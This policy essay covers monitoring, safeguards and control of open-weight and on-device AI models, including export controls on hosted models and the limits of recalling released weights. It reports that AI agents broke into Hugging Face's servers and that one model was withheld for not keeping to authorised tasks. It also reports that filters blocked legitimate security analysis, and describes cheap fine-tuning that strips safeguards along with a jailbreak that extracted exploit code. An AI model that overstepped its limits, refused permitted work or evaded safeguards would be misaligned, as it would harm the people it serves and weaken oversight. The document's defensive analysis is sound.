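Telemetry, the reports that software sends to its maker, can contain anything from a count of crashes to entire conversations. The maker decides what to collect, and some makers collect little. Google says that AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, keeps no record of prompts or answers after handling them.

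Telemetry can measure use without revealing who uses what. Suppose a phone maker wants to know how many owners run a certain model. Each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a share s of owners run the model, the share of phones reporting "yes" is:

- reported share = s/2 + 1/4

If 30% of phones report "yes", about 10% of owners run the model. With 100,000 phones, the estimate should be within 0.6 percentage points of the true share 19 times out of 20. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. The estimate covers only phones that take part, and people who want to hide their use would switch reporting off.

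A scanner on the device could look for known model files or read the prompts and answers. An employer can require one on office computers. On a personal computer, the owner can usually remove the scanner or install another operating system. Phone makers have more control over their devices.

A scanner that reads prompts would also raise many false alarms. Suppose people send local models a billion prompts a day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A scanner that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would raise a million false alarms a day to find 90 real cases. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations, most of them harmless.

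Marks in a model's output, called watermarks, don't require access to the device. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a method for text. Before choosing each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculate:

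- z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text should have about as many green tokens as red ones, which gives a z-score near zero. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the z-score is 5.7, and a score that high would occur by chance about once in 100 million times. Images can carry similar patterns in their pixels.

A watermark shows that watermarking software produced the text. It doesn't reveal the prompt or, unless each user has a separate key, the user. When the program that runs the model adds the watermark, a local user can choose a program that doesn't. Researchers have trained models to produce the watermark themselves, but further training can erase it. A watermark also reveals nothing about someone who reads an answer and never shares it.

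Once police have seized a device, a forensic examination may find model files, saved conversations, generated images and records of when programs ran. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights are public. Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images, and investigators then found his text prompts on his devices. They learned how he had used the model only because he had shared its output on a monitored service.

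Some devices yield less than this, because encryption can keep police out and some programs don't save conversations. Forensics can help establish what a suspect did, but it can't find a suspect among millions of users.

### The privacy argument

The case against monitoring local use runs as follows:

1. People have good reason to keep some medical, legal and business information from companies and governments.
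2. Sending that information to a hosted model exposes it to the host, and possibly to courts and thieves.
3. A local model lets people use AI without this exposure.
4. Monitoring local use would expose the information again, by placing a monitor on the person's own device.
5. Therefore, monitoring would take away the protection of everybody who uses a local model, almost all of them innocent.

Few people dispute the need for confidentiality, and there is good evidence that hosted services can endanger it. In 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that its users had deleted. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of feeding user conversations into Claude. Those conversations included the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, and many of the conversations came through routing services that Americans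 and Europeans commonly use.

Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy. An app may send conversations to its maker, or a backup may copy them to a server. Police can also seize the computer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his case were not privileged, in part because Claude isn't a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them. Using a local model would have removed only the second reason. It wouldn't have kept the conversations from the FBI, which had seized them at his home.

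Privacy is a strong objection to general scanning of content, but it doesn't rule out every way of monitoring local use. A scanner that reads prompts and reports them does expose private information. The objection is much weaker against randomised counts or watermarks, and a warrant to search one suspect's laptop doesn't expose anyone else's.

People who fear undetected misuse reply that a small number of users could do enormous harm. Anthropic argues that providers see threats that even governments can't, and that early warning gives the authorities time to act. Local use removes that warning. The House Homeland Security Committee points to recent break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have a record if the attacker used its own service, but if the attacker ran a copy of the model, the only record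 may be on the attacker's machine.

Monitoring may not catch the people its supporters worry about most. An expert planning an attack could use a program without a scanner, or an old computer. The operator of the biology platform returned within days even though Claude ran on Anthropic's servers. Scanning would catch some careless criminals, which may be worth something, but the people who lost privacy would mostly be those who had no reason to avoid it.

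Apple faced a similar dispute over images of child sexual abuse. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo, designed to stay the same if the photo was resized, and compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple staff would be able to review the matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and would report confirmed cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year.

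Child-protection groups supported the plan because circulating these images continues to harm the children in them. Security researchers criticized it. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software and created an image whose fingerprint matched that of an unrelated image. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and colleagues argued that a government could order a company to add other material, such as political images, to the list. They also warned that criminals could exploit the scanner. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

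Scanning prompts would be harder to justify than Apple's plan to scan photos. Apple had a list of known illegal images, but a prompt scanner would have to judge new text, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as someone planning an attack. Apple would also have checked only photos being uploaded to its servers, so anyone could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos. A scanner for local models would have to read text that never leaves the device.

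Apple kept a more limited tool that warns children about nude images on their phones without reporting the images to Apple or the police. Filters on a local model can likewise block a harmful answer without reporting it to anyone.

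## Who can change the model, and whether its safeguards survive

Apple decides whether iPhone owners can switch off the filters around its model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can decide for themselves whether to keep its filters on, and can also change the model's weights.

### What users can change

| Arrangement | What the user can change | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Instructions and settings, and sometimes the weights, through the provider's fine-tuning service | The provider |
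| Closed on-device model | Instructions and settings, and small add-on weights if the vendor allows them | The vendor |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Whatever the host's service offers | The host, though the user can take the public weights elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Anything | Nobody |

Besides letting customers write their own instructions, some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that version without holding its weights. The provider can reject harmful examples, add safety examples during training, and test the result before the customer uses it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't impose these steps, because other people fine-tune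 the model without oversight.

A provider's checks can miss harmful training data that has been disguised. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting such data as an unsolved problem for these services. But a provider that discovers the deception later can still delete the private version.

Apple keeps similar control over the add-on weights that registered developers train for its on-device model. Under the rules it published in 2025, developers need Apple's permission to ship the weights in an app, and each set works with only one version of the model. When Apple updates the model, developers have to train a new set.

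The owner of an open-weight copy can retrain all the weights, delete some of them or merge them with another model's, although a large enough change can bring legal duties. In practice, owners are limited by their hardware. Low-rank fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter example fits on a gaming card, but full fine-tuning of a model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes of memory. That is the combined GPU memory of 25 servers with eight H100s each, which cost about $550 an hour in total.

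### Why people modify models

Uren reports that Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as many as the example model has in total, so training a similar model from scratch on the same amount of text would also cost at least $10 million. Anysphere started from Moonshot's finished weights, so it only had to pay for the further training.

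Airbnb told the congressional committees investigating Chinese models that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all said they choose models based on flexibility, performance, cost and speed. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access from a provider.

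Other users want abilities that a large company has little reason to provide, such as fluency in a language with few speakers. Some want to undo a developer's choices. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, a restriction that few people outside China would call a safeguard. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on those subjects.

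In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face's staff tried to work out from the attackers' code what it did. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable blocked this work because they misclassified it as an attempt to exploit a weakness. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. It may not have had to change any weights, since running a model without a provider's filters could have been enough. A provider can exempt trusted security teams from its filters, but a team that applies for an exemption during an attack loses time.

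### How safeguards fail

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into them, and the filters around a hosted model are not included with the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone can share such a model, so one skilled person can supply many users who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

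People also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users' small, seemingly harmless changes had this effect, and standard evaluations often failed to detect it. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own letters should therefore repeat the original developer's safety tests on the new version. If the developer later corrects a fault, the bank gets the correction only if it chooses to adopt the update and fine-tune again.

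*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test for the worst case before release by tampering with their own models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Such testing is rare so far. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release to see how dangerous it could become.

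Hossain and colleagues tested whether the safeguards of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters would survive tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, using 40 different settings for each kind. A grading program scored, from 0 to 1, how fully, specifically and convincingly the models complied with harmful requests. The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, because tampering can leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful.

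All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five versions of Llama 3 that had extra training to withstand it. The scores show that the models had stopped refusing, but not that they had become dangerous, because the grader judges whether an answer looks helpful without checking whether the instructions would work.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to make safeguards permanent dates from 2024, when Tamirisa and colleagues published a method that simulates tampering during training. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less, and repeats the process with many simulated attacks. In outline, it minimises:

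- total loss = L(ordinary text, θ) + λ × L(safety, θ′)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack, and λ for the importance of safety relative to ordinary performance. Without the first term, the program could satisfy the second term by ruining the model.

Later tests of the method were discouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate. The paper cites two other groups who found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects. The five hardened versions of Llama 3 whose safeguards failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests included one that Tamirisa's team had trained this way. Part of the difficulty is that the training simulates only a few kinds of tampering, and a real attacker can use another.

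The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that in tests by other people, the best defences last for only several hundred training steps, each of which processes a batch of text and updates the weights once. With 16 passages of 2,048 tokens in each batch, 500 steps use about 16 million tokens. Training the example model on that much text would take an H100 about two hours and cost $6.

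This had changed little by late 2026. Casper and colleagues suggest that there may be fundamental limits to how deeply a developer can remove knowledge a model has already learned. Tse and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this research promising but finds that robust results have been hard to achieve. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) instead addresses how to stop a released model from later learning one chosen ability while leaving it otherwise normal.

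### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns their contents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they measured the effect with a public set of questions on related but harmless facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread between mammals.

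The filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the filter keeps them without further checks. In the second stage, a separate small language model estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous material. The most cautious version skips this stage and removes every document with two or more listed terms, including many harmless ones.

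Running the small model took 0.83% as many FLOP as training the main one. The whole filtering job took 80 H100s a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of text, filtering 36 trillion tokens for the example model would cost about $520,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, roughly 4% of its training cost.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers to the public questions was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores in other subjects didn't fall.

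The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the specialist papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the leading safeguards added after training, which scrambles a model's internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up.

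Casper's statement in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, is too strong. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full attempt to reverse the safeguard takes about 10 hours on an H200, a somewhat newer chip than the H100, and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede in their own paper that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more.

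O'Brien and colleagues expect training material to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Producing the public questions and accompanying papers cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. The documents a filter removes come mostly from the public web, so an attacker would spend more on the expertise to select and check them than on access. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had removed.

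Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the excluded training data is easy to get. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins, and left out viral proteins. Developers of biological models already use this safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

Filtering made the protein models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But public databases hold the missing sequences, and further training on them restored the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on an H100, cost less than $80, and used under half a percent of the computing needed to train the model originally. UK AISI, several of whose staff worked on the study, describes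 filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

The protein study does not settle whether the effects of filtering would last longer in larger models. As the models grew, restoring the ability took more computing and a larger share of the original number of training tokens. But an earlier study of language models found that this share fell with size.

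### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial for one who had read the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them fail again, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

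How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search results. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search can find the information easily, a person could read it without the model's help. But a model may explain a paper to someone who couldn't follow it, or combine information from twenty papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at finding the right documents. Nobody had tested this in large models by August 2026.

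A company that hosts a closed model could make use of the same weakness. It could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and connect the model to a specialist library only for vaccine researchers the company has vetted. Open-weight developers would do better to train the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, then delete those weights from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to 5 billion parameters, which Tse and colleagues still consider small.

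### How UK AISI rates the methods

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team rated the available ways of managing the risks of open-weight models, and described the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two methods as among the most important: filtering the training data to reduce the danger, and audits with full access to the model to measure the danger before release.

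| Method | UK AISI's judgement |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Can resist harmful fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training |
| Training to resist tampering | Dozens of examples can undo current methods within minutes |
| Filters released with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users |
| Marks in the weights that identify a model | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for tracing copies |
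| Audits with full access | Crucial, and should include harmful fine-tuning |

The team warned that future research could change its view. The protein study, published fourteen months later, weakens the case that filtering is a lasting barrier, though filtering remains stronger than any other defence inside the model. Filters can also fail in practice. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the filter applied to gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, and developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to find out why.

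### Declining to use knowledge and lacking it

These results support a distinction between a model that refuses to use knowledge it contains and a model that lacks the knowledge. A little further training on almost any text may bring out knowledge the model already contains, but if the knowledge is missing, somebody has to supply material that teaches it.

Training the example model on 300 million tokens would cost about $110 in computing, compared with $6 for the several hundred steps that defeat the best resistance training. Because both amounts are small, filtering protects best when good training material is hard to assemble, and least when a public database already has it organized, as with viral proteins.

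Two groups of researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model must understand bad behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, because a model can insult someone without specialist knowledge. By contrast, precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove.

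Hacking is a harder case. The argument that filtering can't prevent it runs as follows:

1. Filtering removes an ability only if the ability depends on documents that the developer can identify and do without.
2. The ability to break into computers depends mostly on a general understanding of programming, operating systems and networks.
3. A developer who left that material out would have a model that couldn't program.
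4. Therefore, filtering can't remove most of the ability to hack from a model that programs well.

The second premise is the weakest, because developers also train models by trial and error on programming tasks, which builds skill that removing documents would not prevent. An attacker can also put the target's code in the prompt, and the model then needs general skill more than stored facts. Removing specialised text from the training data, such as the code of known malware and step-by-step accounts of past attacks, might still make a model worse at attacks, and Casper and colleagues treat the question as open.

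Removing the specialised text from the training data would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that could read an attacker's code, and one trained without any malware would have helped them less.

The built-in defences are therefore weakest for an ability in which open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Z.ai responded by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, it cited the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but anyone who has since downloaded GLM-5.3 can modify it like any other open-weight model.

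## Whether a released model can be withdrawn

Z.ai could hold back GLM-5.3's weights for a while because it had not yet published them. A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw it after release. In June 2026 Anthropic, under orders from the American government, switched off its two newest models for users worldwide in a single evening.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

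Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

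On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Willison (2026) had a program sending "hi" to Fable about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, the program got an error message with an instruction to use an older model.

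On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos without a licence. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Mythos returned only for approved American organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

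Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

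If Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7, the order removed little of the ability that prompted it. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Commerce could not have disabled copies people had already downloaded.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, but never one this broad. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology.

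Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the first citation odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce for the factual basis. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required by the emerging-technology law, the second citation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler said in July that Commerce letters of this kind don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences.

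The larger dispute is over what counts as an "export". American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department has not publicly explained why answering a prompt would count as releasing a model. Harvard Law Review predicts that the department will cite the risk of distillation by foreign companies.

The essay makes three objections to that argument:

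- A user sees only the answer, and never the weights, the architecture or the code.
- Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.
- The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, much as a distiller can partly reproduce a model.

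The third objection is weaker than the other two. Reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, whereas Anthropic alleges that distillers have copied some of Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. But distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, and the letter required licences for Anthropic's models themselves. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, but Commerce's letter didn't mention individual answers.

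In January 2025 Commerce introduced a more direct rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That May it announced that it would stop enforcing the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but National Law Review points out that Commerce never removed the text from its regulations.

Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle what counts as an export. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Fable's weights never left American territory, and that only access to its abilities crossed the border. The government has still shown that it can get a hosted model withdrawn. A legally doubtful letter was enough because one company controlled access to Fable and chose to comply. Kessler told Congress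 that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The case that open weights cannot be recalled

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released the open-weight model WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they posted new copies.

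Dawn puts the general claim strongly: once a developer has released a model's weights, no company or government can take them back. The claim rests on four premises:

1. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.
2. Nobody knows who all the holders are.
3. A copy runs without contacting the developer or anyone else.
4. Withdrawing a model means deleting or disabling every copy.
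5. Therefore, nobody can withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

The first premise is true of models of any size. At 100 megabits a second, the compressed 18-gigabyte version of the example model takes 24 minutes to download. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about 35 hours and fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive, so a person can keep a copy at home for years even if they can't run it.

Most people download models from a few sites, chiefly Hugging Face. Those sites may have records of who downloaded what, but the records don't cover copies that people passed on afterwards. Even if a recall got 99.9% of a model's 10,000 holders to delete it, ten people would still have copies, and any of them could post the model again.

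The third premise holds better for small models than for large ones. The example model runs on a gaming card with the internet switched off. K3 is too large for that, so most of its users send their prompts to a host, which can stop offering it. If every large host did so, most people would lose access to K3 even though no copy had been deleted. Someone could still load the weights onto rented servers for $66 an hour, unless the rental company checked what its customers ran.

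The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a recall can be useful without being complete. Carmakers recall faulty cars knowing that some owners will never bring them in, and the repairs still prevent accidents. A partial recall of a model could work similarly against an accidental fault, such as a tendency to write insecure code, since most users would be glad to replace the model. It would work less well against deliberate misuse, because the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most likely to keep it. Reaching 99% of holders might then prevent much less than 99% of the harm.

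Models also lose users as better ones appear. Open-weight models that fit on a laptop improved so much between 2024 and 2026 that few people have a reason to keep using the early ones. But an old model can still do everything it could at release. For some kinds of harm, it becomes less dangerous over time, because software companies fix the flaws it can exploit, but instructions for growing a virus don't stop working. If people leave an old open-weight model for a stronger one, the total danger may rise.

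The copies are therefore permanent, and a determined person can always use them. Other effects of a release are easier to reverse. A developer can delete its official download page, close its own hosted service and stop fixing faults. Companies worried about legal risk may then switch to another model, and beginners may not know where to find the withdrawn one. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control once they publish a model, but thinks governments can still act at certain chokepoints.

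Some customers choose open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them. National Law Review lists the lack of an American off switch among the advantages of Chinese models. Dawn quotes the founder of a music start-up who had come to depend on Fable and saw its sudden loss as a powerful argument for open models. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the routing service OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Since Anthropic withdrew Fable in the middle of June, most of that fall must have had other causes, such as price.

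### What control a developer keeps

Developers have four main ways to keep some control over a model that runs on other people's hardware, two of which depend on the weights staying unpublished.

| Method | Kind of model | What the developer can do later | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Open-weight | Sue, or end the permission of someone who breaks the terms | Holders who are anonymous, abroad or indifferent |
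| Gated downloads | Weights available on application | Refuse further downloads | One approved person who shares the file |
| Remote updates and deletion | Closed on-device | Replace, disable or delete the model | Devices that stay offline, and extracted copies |
| Sealed weights | Closed, on a customer's servers | Stop supplying the key | Physical attacks on the hardware |

Under some licences, a developer gives up the right to withdraw a model. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy and use the work. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Under the stricter Llama licence, Meta can end the permission of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. The original licence for the image model Stable Diffusion reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or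 otherwise", but the model contained no mechanism for doing so.

Developers have seldom, if ever, gone to court to enforce an open-weight licence's rules on use. They first have to discover the breach, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process produces them and copyright normally requires a human author. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to one. Licences work best against large companies, which are easy to find and have lawyers. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement only from large sellers of K3.

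**Gated downloads.** A developer can require people to identify themselves and wait for approval before they download a model. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and organisations. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing them. The French company Mistral supplied a customer with a model for early testing, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees leaked it. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but doesn't remove the copies.

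The risk grows quickly with the number of people approved. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is:

- 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 50 people it is about 5%. Gating can therefore protect a model that a developer shares with a few dozen vetted laboratories, but it mostly delays wider circulation when thousands of people want the weights.

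**Updates and deletion.** The vendor of a closed on-device model can replace or delete it after release, as Chrome does with Gemini Nano. A vendor can also turn off a feature that uses the model. Apple did this in January 2025, when a software update disabled notification summaries for news apps. The summaries, written by the model on the iPhone, had produced false headlines under the BBC's name, including one claiming that a murder suspect had shot himself. Owners who didn't install the update kept the feature. A vendor also can't delete a copy that somebody has already extracted, as people did with an early version of Gemini Nano in 2024.

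**Sealed weights.** Encryption can let a developer disable a model on hardware that the developer doesn't own. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them without the key. When the customer's server starts, it produces a report of the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the report matches the approved software, the developer sends the key, and the server decrypts the weights inside protected memory that its owner can't read. The approved software can also require a new key at regular intervals, such as every week, so that the model stops working if the developer stops sending keys.

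NVIDIA has built this kind of protection into its data-centre chips since the H100, and Google uses it to offer Gemini on servers in customers' own buildings. A server with no internet connection can't receive a command to stop, so its permission has to expire by itself. The protection is also weaker against the server's owner than against a remote hacker. In October 2025, academic researchers attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, including some of the keys that sign the reports. An owner who did the same could trick the developer into sending the key to the weights to an unprotected machine.

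Sealing also removes most of what people want from open weights. The customer keeps its prompts on its own premises but can't inspect the model and can change it only in ways the developer allows.

### The decision before release

A developer can't recall open weights, so it has to judge the danger before release, including the danger from how other people might modify the model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that the company couldn't pull the weights back afterwards.

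OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), estimated how capable gpt-oss could become if somebody with considerable skill and resources retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI retrained one version for biology and one for hacking, and tested both privately. It compared them with its closed model o3 and the best open-weight models of the time. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level of danger at which its rules require extra safeguards.

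The retrained versions did worse than o3 in both areas. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but would not increase it substantially. OpenAI published the weights in August.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against a changing standard, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The complaint about oversight is partly fair. Three groups of outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method, and the company adopted many of their suggestions, but the experts had no say in whether it released the model.

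The more serious problem is that the standard of comparison shifts as new models are released. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense, since withholding it prevents little harm if people can already download something equally dangerous. But if each developer accepts a model that is 5% more dangerous than the last one released, then after 20 such increases the newest model is about 2.7 times as dangerous as the first. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly guards against this, because o3 fell below a fixed level of danger.

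A test before release also can't account for later discoveries. People may find better ways to retrain gpt-oss, or connect it to tools that didn't exist in 2025. OpenAI could restrict a hosted model in response, but its estimate for gpt-oss had to remain accurate for as long as anyone might use the weights.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American developer Thinking Machines Lab, describes a similar study of the company's Inkling models. It covers the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of the worst case. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It accepts that a model can match others in ability and still make harm easier, for instance by being simpler to customise, and says it took this into account. For more capable models, it proposes to widen access in stages,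 starting with monitored access on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model.

Z.ai followed roughly this course when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights in 2026. OpenAI went further in September by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, from the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model did not meet the company's standard for keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

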